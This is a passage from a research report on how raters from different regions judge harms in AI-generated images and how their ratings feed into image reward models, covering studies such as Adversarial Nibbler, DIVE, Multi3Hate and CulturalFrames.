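| Punjab | 6,886 | 120 |
| PLACES in total | 26,139 | 524 |
| *Adversarial Nibbler* | 3,025 | 104 |

The total of 524 people may be too low, because 58% of the records from Karnataka don't identify the submitter.

The first round of the online challenge in *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) ran from July to October 2023. The researchers used website visits to estimate that 57.5% of participants were in North America, 21% in Asia, 13% in Europe and 7% in Latin America. They describe African participation as "negligible" in one place and say in another that there was none. One participant supplied more than a third of that round's submissions, so the collection partly reflects that person's interests.

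The two projects found different mixes of harms. Participants in the first round of *Adversarial Nibbler* marked 55% of their submissions as sexually explicit and 27% as stereotypes or bias (they could choose more than one category). In PLACES, stereotypes and bias was the most common category, and sexually explicit images were relatively uncommon. Nigerian students reported more hate and harassment than the others. The images that students flagged in Nigeria and Ghana often targeted race or ethnicity, while religion was more prominent in both Indian collections.

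These differences may reflect what people in each place worry about, but the universities also organised the work differently. The two in India set weekly quotas and paid a fixed amount, while the ones in Nigeria and Ghana paid per prompt. Because each region had only one university, the effect of the region can't be separated from that of the university.

About 58% of the local project's prompts mentioned something specific to a culture, compared with 74% in *Adversarial Nibbler*. But the references in the online challenge leaned heavily towards art, while the students more often mentioned food, places, rituals and social relations. Local participation apparently broadened the range of subjects.

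### Harms that had no category

The submission form listed four types of harm: sexual content, violence, stereotypes and bias, and hate or harassment. Participants could also choose "other" and explain in their own words. About 15% of the submissions came with written comments. A language model sorted these into themes, and two researchers read the examples in each theme. Only 0.3% of the Nigerian submissions, about 15, had comments, so the researchers left Nigeria out of this analysis. The cat's eye example comes from an earlier brainstorming session.

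Rastogi and colleagues use the term "normative dissonance" for a mismatch between the harms listed in safety guidelines and the moral boundaries of a local community. Many examples showed people breaking religious norms. Students flagged pictures of a Hindu man eating beef in front of an image of the god Ganesha, a Sikh man smoking at the Golden Temple in Amritsar, and people wearing sandals in a temple. They also objected to pictures of peacocks kept as pets, a practice Indian wildlife law forbids.

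In some of these cases, the model drew exactly what the student had requested, but in others it introduced the problem. When a student in Karnataka asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect, the model drew a child shaking hands, whereas the student expected the child to touch the elder's feet. When a student in Ghana asked for an African man waving, the model drew the man waving with his left hand, which people there frown upon. These images are stronger evidence of a fault in the model because the students had not asked for anything improper.

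The students also flagged omens and taboos. Examples from Punjab included broken mirrors and black cats crossing a road, and one student in Karnataka objected to a monitor lizard in a house because people believe it brings misfortune. Many Europeans know that broken mirrors and black cats are supposed to bring bad luck, but few would call a picture of them harmful, so the disagreement is more likely to come from different values than from missing knowledge.

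Sometimes even a local rater could not find the harm from the image alone. One submission from Ghana showed Ga fishermen fishing on a Tuesday, which is taboo. A picture of fishermen at sea doesn't show what day it is, so a rater would also need to see the prompt.

Missing knowledge better explains what the researchers call erasure, the most common failure in the comments. One model drew a bed for "Boneshaker", a type of truck well known in Ghana. Another drew the Hindu goddess Saraswati with a guitar instead of her traditional instrument, the veena. A prompt for an Ewe surgeon (the Ewe are a West African ethnic group) produced a White man operating on a sheep. An outsider who had never heard of the Ewe might think the model had followed the prompt.

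Students and outsiders may also judge ordinary categories, such as sexual content, differently. One student objected to "sexual intimacy" in a picture of two people sharing an umbrella. An automatic safety filter classified as safe 85% of the images that students had labelled sexually explicit. The filter may have missed some explicit images, but the students may also have applied a stricter standard.

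### Who rated the same images

PLACES shows that local people report these harms, but not that outsiders would miss them, because no outsiders rated the same images. The lecturers who checked the submissions also worked at the students' own universities. *Adversarial Nibbler* doesn't show this either, because its participants wrote their own prompts, only 83 of which also appear in PLACES. They may have failed to report a taboo about fishing only because nobody asked for a picture of it. They did find some similar problems, including breaches of religious dietary rules.

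PLACES is good for discovering types of harm but unsuitable for estimating how often ordinary users would encounter them, because the students who made its 26,139 submissions were asked to find failures. The researchers also steered the submissions by giving regular feedback, praising examples that revealed new local harms, and discouraging short prompts such as "Indian man".

All the participants were university students, who are younger and probably more familiar with Western media than most people in their regions. Older residents might, for example, be more concerned about omens. The work can also be distressing. In Punjab, where the project paid for a mental health counsellor, about 39% of the students used the service.

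*Adversarial Nibbler* did include a second set of judgements. Five professional raters, from a pool of 14 trained in safety work, reviewed each submission from the first round:

| Type of harm | Marked by participants | Marked by at least one rater | Marked by at least three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |

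The raters largely agreed with the participants about how many images were sexually explicit, but a majority of raters almost never agreed that an image showed a stereotype. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds and experiences strongly influence what they consider a stereotype, and say that the professional raters were probably much less diverse than the participants.

However, this comparison does not cleanly separate local people from outsiders. Most participants were in North America, and the paper does not give the professional raters' locations. Training may also have taught the raters to use a narrower definition, and participants knew what they had meant their prompts to show. *Whose View of Safety?* later collected a more varied group's ratings of images from the challenge. Still, a majority rule can remove many reported harms. A developer who counted only harms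 that most of the professional raters confirmed would have kept 3 stereotyped images, although participants had reported 407.

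## How much of the disagreement is due to the rater's country

In the Gemini study, the Ugandan group called 60% of its images demeaning, and the Swiss group called none of its images demeaning. Kiden and colleagues showed each group only pictures of its own country, so the Ugandan raters may have been stricter, the pictures of Uganda may have been more demeaning, or both.

### Two groups and two sets of images

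Separating the two causes would require both groups to rate both sets of images. The table shows two possible results. The own-country figures are real, and the others are invented.

| Raters | Outcome A: Ugandan images | Outcome A: Swiss images | Outcome B: Ugandan images | Outcome B: Swiss images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ugandan | 60% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Swiss | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In outcome A, the Ugandan raters are 20 points stricter on both sets of images (60 against 40, and 20 against 0). Both groups of raters also score the Ugandan images 40 points worse. Together, these two differences account for the whole 60-point gap.

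In outcome B, the two groups agree about the Swiss images, and only the Ugandan raters see anything demeaning in the Ugandan ones. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the difference between the groups depends on which images they rate. The size of the interaction is the difference between the groups on Ugandan images minus their difference on Swiss images. It is 20 − 20 = 0 in outcome A and 60 − 0 = 60 in outcome B.

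A developer would respond differently to each outcome. In A, Swiss raters would catch many of the demeaning Ugandan images, and the main task would be to improve the image model. In B, only Ugandan raters would reveal the problem. The own-country figures are 60% and 0% in both cases, so distinguishing the outcomes requires a crossed design, in which raters from both countries rate both sets of images.

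A crossed design also needs several raters from each country, so that one person's taste isn't mistaken for a national difference. Comparing the percentage of images each group flags isn't enough, because two groups could each flag 40% of the images without flagging the same ones.

### A crossed study of harm in generated images

No published study appears to have asked people in several countries how offensive they find the same generated images. Hall and colleagues used a crossed design across three regions but asked about likeness, not offensiveness. The closest study of harm in generated images is *Whose View of Safety?*, which compares ethnic groups, ages and genders.

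The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, recruited 637 people through Prolific, a website for finding people to take part in studies. The participants formed 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 images, shown with their prompts. People from at least 20 groups rated each image. The team called the dataset DIVE.

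Overall agreement was low, with a coefficient of 0.24. But the images came from *Adversarial Nibbler*, and the team favoured those that earlier raters had disagreed about, so the figure doesn't apply to generated images in general.

Ethnicity made a modest difference. A randomly chosen Black rater has a 0.57 probability of giving a higher score for harm to themselves than a randomly chosen White rater, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For harm to others, the probability is 0.53. For women compared with men, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.52. For the youngest raters compared with the oldest, the probability for harm to themselves is 0.503, a difference that is statistically significant but too small to matter.

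Small differences can still change the verdict on an image. Safety teams often have only three to five ratings per image, so the researchers simulated the effect of taking them all from one group. For each image, they drew five ratings at random from the group and five from everyone else, then checked whether the group's average was above the cut-off for "unsafe" while the other average was below it. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images where this happened in at least half of the draws.

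Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, which covers stereotypes and hate, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged between 24 and 28 (about 5 or 6%) that the other raters would have passed. White raters passed 17 that the others would have flagged. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the results don't include a comparison with randomly drawn groups.

### An index of how distinct a group is

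A group's average score doesn't show whether its members agree with each other. For this, the DIVE team used the group association index, which Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, define as:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

Suppose four people each flag five of ten images, so any two of them would agree on five images on average by chance. Two of the four belong to the same group and agree on eight images, which is three more than chance out of a possible five, so their agreement coefficient is 0.6. They agree with the other two people on an average of seven images, which gives a coefficient of 0.4. The index is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. An index of 1 would mean that group members agree with outsiders as often as with each other, and an index below 1 would mean that they agree with outsiders more often.

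These are some of the results for DIVE:

| Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 18–27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| Black, all ages | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| White, all ages | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| South Asian, all ages | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| Latinx, all ages | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| East Asian, all ages | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| East Asian, 44 or older | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

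Young Black raters in DIVE stand out most, but even they often disagreed with each other. Raters in the broad ethnic categories agreed with their own group hardly more than with everyone else. Most of the disagreement is therefore between individuals rather than between ethnic groups.

The index can also make a small difference look large. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied it to ratings of offensive text from eight world regions. People over 50 in what they call the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) had the highest value, 2.2. Agreement was 0.14 within that group and 0.06 with others. Both figures are close to chance level, so the high ratio doesn't mean these raters shared a clear view of what is offensive.

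### Comparison with trained raters

Five professional raters had reviewed each image for *Adversarial Nibbler*. These "policy raters" had called 24% of the images in DIVE unsafe by majority vote. The team compared these verdicts and the results of two automatic safety filters with the judgements of its own raters. It scored each image by taking the higher of each rater's two answers (harm to themselves and harm to others), then the most common of those values across its raters.

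By this standard, the policy raters and both filters missed a large share of the harmful "bias" images. Both filters and a majority of the policy raters had passed 307 of the 450 bias images. The policy raters missed fewer of the violent and sexually explicit images.

The comparison makes the policy raters look worse than it should, partly because the team chose images that had caused disagreement. For 366 of the 1,000 images, the original participant had reported the image as unsafe and all five policy raters had passed it. Any of these that DIVE's raters considered harmful was therefore certain to count as a miss by the policy raters. Taking the higher of two answers also makes the standard stricter.

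The comparison also doesn't show why the two sets of raters disagreed. The policy raters might have missed harms because of their training or their backgrounds. The researchers had no demographic information about the policy raters and acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

### Why ethnicity can't stand in for region

All of DIVE's raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. They also had to be fluent in English and have at least a technical or community college education. The published results don't separate the two countries, so DIVE can't show whether ratings differ even between them.

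The ethnic categories are also very broad. "South Asian" includes people from Southeast Asian backgrounds, and "East Asian" includes people from Middle Eastern backgrounds. A Korean American and a British Iraqi would both count as East Asian, which may be one reason agreement in that category was low.

Even with narrower categories, a British Indian in Leicester would be a poor substitute for someone in Chennai. The British Indian belongs to a minority and may dislike a stereotyped picture because neighbours or colleagues have applied the stereotype to them. Someone in Chennai belongs to the majority and may barely notice the stereotype, or may object to something else, such as a mistake about caste or region. The British Indian also shares news, television and schools with the White British rater, so two ethnic groups in one country could agree more than people in two countries.

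Prabhakaran and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When people in the United States judged the safety of chatbot conversations, the index for racial groups ranged from 0.87 to 1.14. For the eight world regions judging offensive text, it ranged from 1.00 to 1.36, with the highest value in Sub-Saharan Africa. This suggests that region matters more than race, but the evidence is weak because the tasks were different.

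### The same memes in five countries

The closest study to a test in which people from several countries rate how offensive they find the same generated images is *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024), which used captioned internet memes. The researchers recruited 445 people from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China, and translated the captions of 300 English memes into four more languages, one for each of the other countries. At least five people from each country then labelled each meme as hate speech or not, and the majority label was used as that country's label.

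The ratings of some memes closely resembled outcome B. One meme was a joke about arriving "just in time" for New Year in Cologne, and only the German raters considered it hate speech. Hundreds of people reported sexual offences committed in the city on New Year's Eve 2015, which led to a bitter argument about refugees.

On average, the verdicts from any two countries matched on 74% of the memes. Agreement was highest between the United States and Germany (78%) and lowest between the United States and India (67%).

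Small panels would sometimes disagree even if nationality made no difference. To measure this, Bui and colleagues repeatedly formed pairs of five-person panels at random from all the countries. These mixed panels disagreed on 21% of the memes, while national panels disagreed on 26% on average, so about four fifths of the average disagreement between countries would also be expected between mixed panels. For the United States and India, which disagreed on 33%, the share is a little under two thirds.

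This calculation probably understates the effect of country, because each random panel mixed people from several countries, and two panels from the same country might have agreed on more than 79%. The calculation is still a useful check on any study that compares a few people from each country and attributes the whole difference to culture.

Indian raters were stricter overall, but this explains only part of the disagreement. They labelled 60% of the memes as hate speech, while American raters labelled 51%. If the only difference were a lower threshold among Indian raters, the two countries would have disagreed on just 9% of the memes. They disagreed on 33%, so Indian raters must have flagged about 21% that American raters passed, and American raters about 12% that Indian raters passed.

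Agreement also depended on the subject. It averaged 78% for memes about religion, 69% for those about nationalities and 61% for those about transgender people. Between the United States and China, agreement on memes about transgender people was only 42%, but this was one of 15 topics, so the figure may be based on about 20 memes.

Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why raters from the two countries disagreed. The team classified nearly 85% of the explanations as cultural, including different norms and stereotypes that exist in only one country. About 10% concerned ambiguity and 5% language errors. This is hard to reconcile with the random panels, which suggest that much of the disagreement would occur regardless of country. People who are asked why two countries' raters disagree may find a cultural reason even when five other Americans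 would have agreed with the Indian raters.

Memes are also an imperfect guide to generated images, because a meme's insult is often in its caption, and a generated picture of a person in Mexico usually has no caption.

### Language models in place of foreign raters

In *CuRSE-Bench*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) compared six regions, but the raters were a language model playing different roles. For each region, they told the model that it was an anthropologist specialising in that region and gave it some regional background. A seventh version had no region. All seven versions scored the same 13,357 image prompts from 0 to 10 for a particular type of harm.

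Most of the prompts described scenes that look ordinary in most places but are harmful in one region. One for Europe described a tourist holding up two fingers with the back of the hand facing the camera, a rude gesture in Britain. The other 2,648 were control prompts that should seem harmful anywhere, such as one for a hidden camera in a changing room.

The control prompts help show whether a judge recognises local insults or is just strict. A strict judge should score both kinds of prompt higher, while one who recognises a local insult should score only the region-specific prompts higher. On the region-specific prompts, the version for the relevant region gave an average score of 7.74, compared with 6.92 for the version without a region. On the controls, the difference was only 0.02. Each regional version also scored its own region's prompts higher than the other five versions did, by an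 average of 0.85 points.

This pattern is closer to outcome B than to outcome A, but it describes a language model's behaviour, not people's. Twenty-six people checked the prompts, but each judged only those for their own region, and the team discarded any that a native speaker didn't confirm as harmful. The team didn't test whether people from other regions would miss the harm. The study also leaves out Africa, and the model judged descriptions of scenes, not images.

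The DIVE team tested how well a small language model could imitate the ratings of particular groups of people, and it did poorly. When the prompt specified the age, gender and ethnicity to represent, the correlation between the model's scores and the real ratings was about 0.23, compared with about 0.02 without that information. It is uncertain whether the demographic details caused this improvement, because the prompt that included them also explained that 4 meant "very unsafe", while the other prompt did not say which end of the scale was which.

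### Who ends up in a national sample

Even when people in two countries rate the same images, their ratings may differ because of who took part. In *CulturalFrames*, 78% of the sample in Chile was male, compared with 32% in China. The average age was 31 in Chile and 44 in Japan.

In DIVE, women's scores for harm to themselves averaged 0.23 points higher than men's on a scale from 0 to 4. Because the Chinese group had a larger share of women, this difference would put its average about 0.1 points above the Chilean one even if men in the two countries scored alike and so did women. Researchers can correct for this by comparing men with men and women with women across the two countries, if they have enough of each.

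Other differences are harder to correct. Hall and colleagues' raters in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia were all fluent in English and did the tasks in it. In Egypt or Indonesia, people who do paid online work in English are probably younger, more urban and better educated than most people there, and have probably seen more foreign films and websites. They may resemble online workers in Spain more than farmers in their own country. A study of such people could underestimate the differences between countries.

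Researchers also sometimes recruit migrants or visitors when they can't find enough residents. Bui and colleagues initially required raters to live in the country they represented, but relaxed the rule for India and China when they ran out of participants. For *Culture-TRIP* (2025), 66 people with at least three years of "cultural experience" in one of eight countries ranked generated images by offensiveness and other qualities. They could have been lifelong residents, emigrants or foreign students. Living abroad made the Irish participants in the Gemini study more sensitive, but apparently not the Nigerian ones, so no standard adjustment can turn migrants' ratings into residents' ratings.

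### What "offensive" means, and how people use a scale

Researchers have to translate the question for people who don't speak English, and many languages have no exact equivalent of "offensive". In German, for example, a translator might choose *beleidigend*, which means insulting, or *anstößig*, which is closer to indecent. A picture that stereotypes Mexicans as lazy is insulting but not indecent, so German raters who are asked whether it is *anstößig* could appear more tolerant of national stereotypes than British raters who hold the same views.

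Raters may also understand a question differently even when everyone is asked in English. Rege and colleagues asked whether an image seemed "offensive or harmful to you", which combines two judgements. Someone who finds a picture rude but harmless has to decide which of the two to base their answer on.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), which collected ratings of text from people in eight regions, included five clearly inoffensive items among the 40 that each person rated, as a check. These can identify people who misunderstood the task or answered at random. They can't show whether two groups mean the same thing by "offensive", because someone who thinks it means "indecent" would also rate all five items inoffensive.

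People also use rating scales differently. Some often choose the highest and lowest scores, while others stay near the middle. Suppose two groups feel the same about three images, but one scores them 1, 3 and 5 and the other scores them 2, 3 and 4. If only a score of 5 counts as offensive, the first group flags one image and the second flags none. If these scoring habits differ between countries, they will look like differences in opinion.

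A common way to correct for differences in how raters use the scale is to subtract each rater's average and divide by the spread of their scores, which would make the two groups' ratings identical. But if one group really is more offended by everything, this removes that difference too. Asking raters which of two images is more offensive also avoids the scale problem, but it can't show whether they find both images offensive or neither.

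A crossed design only partly solves this problem. In outcome A, the Ugandan raters' figure could be 20 points higher because they are more easily offended, because they use the word "demeaning" more freely, or because the sample happened to include stricter people. Outcome B is harder to explain in these ways, because a general habit should also have raised the Ugandan raters' figure for the Swiss images, which is zero.

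## Turning ratings from several regions into one reward

A reward signal gives each image a single number, so a developer has to combine ratings from different regions even after learning exactly how raters in each region judge the image. Changing the share of raters from each region can change which of two images gets the higher number, even if no rater's judgment changes.

### From votes to a score

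Reward models usually learn from comparisons. A rater sees two images made from the same prompt and picks one, and training adjusts the model until its scores fit the picks. The standard link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

chance that a rater prefers image A to image B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is the reward of A minus the reward of B, and the right-hand side is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, d is 0 and the chance is 50%. If A's reward is 1 higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it is 3 higher, about 95%. The chance depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it.

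Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, use this formula to train a reward model on ratings from ten countries. For each comparison, the training software computes a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the chance that the current scores give to the preferred image. It then adjusts the model to make the penalties smaller. If a share p of raters pick A and the scores give A a chance of q, the average penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This is smallest when q equals p, so with enough votes the rewards settle where

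d = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose raters are shown two pictures for the prompt "a person in Kampala", one of someone on a city street and one of someone beside a thatched hut, and that 80% of raters from the region prefer the street but only 30% of other raters do. If w is the share of raters who are from the region, the street picture's share of the votes is 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w), or 0.3 + 0.5w.

| In-region raters | Votes for the street | Reward of street minus reward of hut | Street images after tuning |
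|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | −0.62 | 22% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 | 60% |
| 100% | 80% | +1.39 | 94% |

With 10% in-region raters, the hut gets the higher reward. The sign flips at 40%, and above that the street gets the higher reward.

The reward model has no information about who voted. It would also give a difference of +0.20 if 55% of raters in every region preferred the street, so a disagreement between regions can produce the same score as ordinary differences in taste.

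### How tuning enlarges a majority

The last column of the table shows what happens when a developer tunes an image model on these rewards. If the only aim were a higher reward, the model would end up drawing nothing but the higher-scoring picture. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a penalty of strength b, the best balance between the two aims is

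new odds of a street = old odds of a street × e^(d/b)

The odds are the share of street images divided by the share of hut images. The table uses a b of 0.5 and an original model that draws each picture half the time, so the old odds are 1. With half the raters in-region, the new odds are e^(0.20/0.5), or about 1.5, so 60% of the images show a street.

At this strength, tuning enlarges every majority. An option with 80% of the vote makes up 94% of the images, and one with 35% makes up 22%. If b were 1, the images would match the votes exactly. If it were 0.1, an option with 55% of the vote would make up 88% of the images. The developer's choice of b can therefore matter as much as the choice of raters.

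The result also depends on how often the original model draws each scene. If it draws huts 90% of the time, the old odds of a street are 1/9. With half the raters in-region, only 14% of the tuned model's images would show a street, even though the street won the vote. Even if every rater were in-region, only 64% would.

The formula describes an ideal result. In practice, one network learns from image comparisons covering many subjects. If few of those comparisons show Kampala, the network's scores for images of Kampala will depend mostly on what raters preferred in other images.

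### Where the raters live

Applying this arithmetic to a real reward model requires knowing where its raters live. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest collections of image preferences, with 1.17 million comparisons. Some come from users of the image generator Midjourney, who picked their favourites on the chat platform Discord. For the rest, between 9 and 19 raters judged each pair. The paper's description of how the team chose and checked these raters covers their skill but not their countries.

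To qualify, raters had to match the choices of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. This keeps out careless raters, but it also favours those who share the artists' taste. A rater who agrees with the artists on 90% of such pairs has a 96% chance of passing, compared with 24% for one who agrees on 70%. If taste differs between regions, the test could unintentionally change the regional mix of raters.

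Ma and colleagues then trained only on pairs with high agreement among raters, giving the threshold as 90% in one place and 95% in another. If this means simple percentage agreement, a pair with nine raters meets either threshold only when all nine agree. Suppose one in-region rater and eight from elsewhere judge the Kampala pair. They would be unanimous only about 1% of the time, and a unanimous verdict would be about 220 times as likely to favour the hut as the street. The filter would discard most of the evidence of disagreement and keep cases where the local rater happened to agree with the other eight.

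HPSv3 allows for uncertainty by predicting a range for each score instead of one number. However, it treats inconsistent ratings as uncertainty or error on the raters' part, and it cannot represent two groups that each have a clear but different preference.

It is no easier to tell where the raters for older datasets lived. PickScore's raters were anonymous, and Abdel Magid and colleagues don't mention where the raters for ImageReward and HPS lived. Among makers of current image models, OpenAI mentions human trainers for ChatGPT Images 2.5 but doesn't say how much of the data came from them.

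Developers can disclose more about their raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a set of preferences for training language models, and reports that its 3,603 raters lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The raters were told to follow their own opinions instead of an external standard. A developer can calculate how a different mix of countries would change the rewards because each vote has a country attached.

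### What current reward models favour

Researchers can also examine a reward model's scores directly. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that adjusting the starting noise to raise the HPS reward turned most non-White people in the images White. When they lowered the reward instead, images of Asian, Black and Latino people kept their original classification more often. With HPS and ImageReward, some images of other people became images of Black people.

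The team then compared scores for matched images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest. This held even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest", so an association between White people and good qualities can't explain the ranking. VQAScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, ranked images of White people highest for flattering prompts but much lower for unflattering ones.

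Occupations had the largest effect on the gender gap. In one set of matched faces, about 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gaps between women and men named a job. The gaps tended to follow the share of women in each job in the United States, so men's faces scored higher for jobs that mostly men do there. Men's faces also scored higher for many jobs that mostly women do, but women's faces did not score higher for jobs that mostly men do. A developer who tuned a model on these scores could make its images for every country reflect the gender split of American jobs.

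Optimising for PickScore also raised the share of images that an automatic classifier flagged as sexual, by 19 percentage points when the prompt asked for a woman and 7 points when it asked for a man. Standards of modesty differ between regions, as the students' reports from India showed, so raters in some places would probably object to this more than raters in others.

In these experiments, Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted the starting noise but did not retrain any image model. They classified race by comparing images with photographs from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects described themselves as Asian, Black, Latino or White. They did not test nationality or scenery, so the results don't show whether HPS would score the hut higher than the street.

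Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) tested something closer to that question in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*. They paired a correct but untypical image with a more typical one that got a detail of the prompt wrong, such as the number of books on a desk. About 14,000 of their 45,400 pairs showed people, and these covered nationality, religion and sexual orientation. Reward models and other automatic scorers often rated the typical but wrong image at least as high as the correct one, while six human raters followed the prompt more closely. By the same logic, a scorer might rate an image of a hut highly for "a person in Kampala" because huts are typical of the pictures it was trained on, whatever the prompt says about the setting.

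Part of the skew is already present in people's choices. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, found that the preferences used to train PickScore and HPS favoured images of White people. Reward models trained on them amplified the imbalance and passed it on to a video generator. The raters may not have been prejudiced, since they could only choose among the images on offer, and image generators may have drawn White people better. Cai and colleagues also steered the video generator using preference datasets with a different balance of people. This supports the main lesson of the Kampala example, although they changed which images won, not where the raters lived.

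The wording of the task also affects the reward. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett had 47 people rank faces. Participants ranked the faces they found attractive higher, and the effect was stronger when they were asked about "aesthetic preference" than about "image fidelity/quality". In four of five reward models trained on human preferences, attractiveness was the facial attribute most strongly correlated with the score. The exception was ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put the least emphasis on personal taste.

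### Ratings from raters in ten countries

*CulturalFrames* provides a larger set of ratings by in-region raters. The team used a language model to turn descriptions of customs from the *Cultural Atlas*, an educational website, into 983 short prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals. Four image models, including GPT-Image and FLUX.1, generated 3,637 images from these prompts. Three people from the country shown rated each image, giving 10,911 ratings in total. The raters had to be citizens who were born in the country, had spent most of their childhood there and still lived there, though the team relaxed the residence rule for China.

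Raters gave images less than full marks for matching the prompt 44% of the time. In 68% of those cases, something the prompt named was missing or wrong, such as pierogi that didn't look like pierogi. In 49%, the fault was in something the prompt implied but didn't name, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. Some images had both faults. Raters in Japan and Iran mostly complained about implied details, while those in Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil mostly complained about named ones.

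The agreement coefficients were 0.32 for the match with the prompt, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score. Raters sometimes penalised the same fault differently. For example, two Polish raters objected to the pierogi, but one scored the image's match with the prompt at 0 and the other at 0.5.

The overall score correlated only weakly with whether the rater saw a stereotype (−0.21), compared with 0.68 for the match with the prompt. Tuning a model on the overall score would therefore strongly reward following the prompt but only weakly reward avoiding stereotypes. Raters also saw just one image per model for each prompt, so they could not notice if a model drew the same stereotype every time.

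Existing automatic scores correlated weakly with these ratings. For how well images matched the prompt, the best score, UnifiedReward, had a correlation of 0.31 with the human ratings. But the human raters' correlation with each other was only 0.38, so no automatic score could be expected to do much better. The gap between these two correlations was wider for image quality. HPSv2 did relatively badly on the overall score despite being trained on human preferences. The team suggests that those preferences came from too narrow a range of people and prompts.

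UnifiedReward's training did not focus on culture, but it also did much better than the general-purpose model it was built from, whose correlation was 0.17. Training a model to judge images apparently helps even without local knowledge.

### A reward model trained on those ratings

Chang and Chen used the ratings to pair images so that raters had scored one higher than the other, then trained a small vision-language model to predict which one. The model's fixed instruction is to consider local customs and penalise generic stereotypes. For the prompt "Friends enjoying feijoada together at a Brazilian home", a rater had objected that one image had green peas in the stew, which traditionally contains black beans. The model gave that image a reward of 0.87 and the other 1.38. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference of 0.51 corresponds to a prediction that about 62% of raters would prefer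 the image without peas.

The model picked the image with the higher human score in 83.49% of pairs:

| Scorer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Chang and Chen's model | 83.49% |
| VQAScore | 76.83% |
| GPT-4o | 72.54% |
| PickScore | 67.96% |
| CLIPScore | 52.60% |

Guessing would give 50%. The comparison favours the new model because only it had trained on pairs from this collection. The test set was about 15% of the 3,323 pairs, or 500, so the margin of error is around 3 points. When Chang and Chen tested the model without the instruction about customs, its accuracy fell to 74.68%, below VQAScore's. Some of that drop may have occurred simply because the model had trained with the instruction.

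A more important limit is that Chang and Chen first dropped about 9% of the pairs because the human scores were too close. Scores can be close because the two images are equally good or because raters strongly disagree. Suppose three raters give an image of a street 5, 5 and 1, and an image of a hut 3, 4 and 4. Both images average 3.67, so the filter would drop the pair, even though two raters prefer the street and one prefers the hut. Chang and Chen acknowledge that their results may not extend to pairs on which people disagree, and those pairs matter most for a reward meant to serve several regions.

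All the ratings came from people connected with the country in the image, so this is an in-region reward, like the last row of the Kampala table, and doesn't measure what outsiders prefer. Chang and Chen haven't yet used the reward to tune an image model, so nobody knows whether it would produce better images or just new clichés that score well.

### Machine judges checked by a few people

Researchers increasingly use vision-language models as judges and check a sample of their scores against human ratings. The result depends on who the human raters are. For IMPLICIT-Bench, the twelve raters were unpaid student volunteers from Dai and colleagues' research group. They rated 300 images from 100 scenes, and their average ratings correlated at 0.76 with one machine judge and 0.78 with the other.

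Only two of the 100 scenes, six images in total, concerned nationality. For those images, the correlations were 0.02 and 0.59, and the agreement coefficient among the students was 0.11. Six images are too few to show whether the machine judges work on nationality, and the study has no other evidence on the question.

Dai and colleagues excluded one of their thirteen raters because that person's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the others', below the limit of 0.4 they had set in advance. Such a limit removes people who answer at random, but it would also remove a group's only rater from a region where the images mean something different.

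*Jury Duty* (2026), a test of machine judges on culturally ambiguous images, used ten human raters, all aged 24 to 30. They had to identify with the culture, speak its language and spend at least ten hours a week on the country's social media, none of which required them to live there. These raters, recruited through university groups, may see an image quite differently from their grandparents.

### Alternatives to pooling every vote

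A developer who knows where raters live can give their votes different weights. The table shows what several rules for combining votes do in the Kampala case, with the same penalty strength and even starting odds as before. It doesn't show whether the rules are fair.

| Rule | Reward of street minus reward of hut | Street images after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all votes, 10% of them in-region | −0.62 | 22% |
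| Equal weight for two regions | +0.20 | 60% |
| Equal weight for three regions | −0.13 | 43% |
| Score of the worst-off region | +0.27 | 63% |
| Separate reward: in-region raters | +1.39 | 94% |
| Separate reward: other raters | −0.85 | 16% |
| Jury of five in-region raters and four others | +0.31 | 65% |

The developer can **give each region equal weight**. If only 10 of 100 votes come from in-region raters, counting each of those votes nine times gives both groups 90 votes. The street then wins with 55%. The result is noisier because so much depends on ten people. By a standard formula, the 100 weighted votes are only as informative as 36 ordinary ones.

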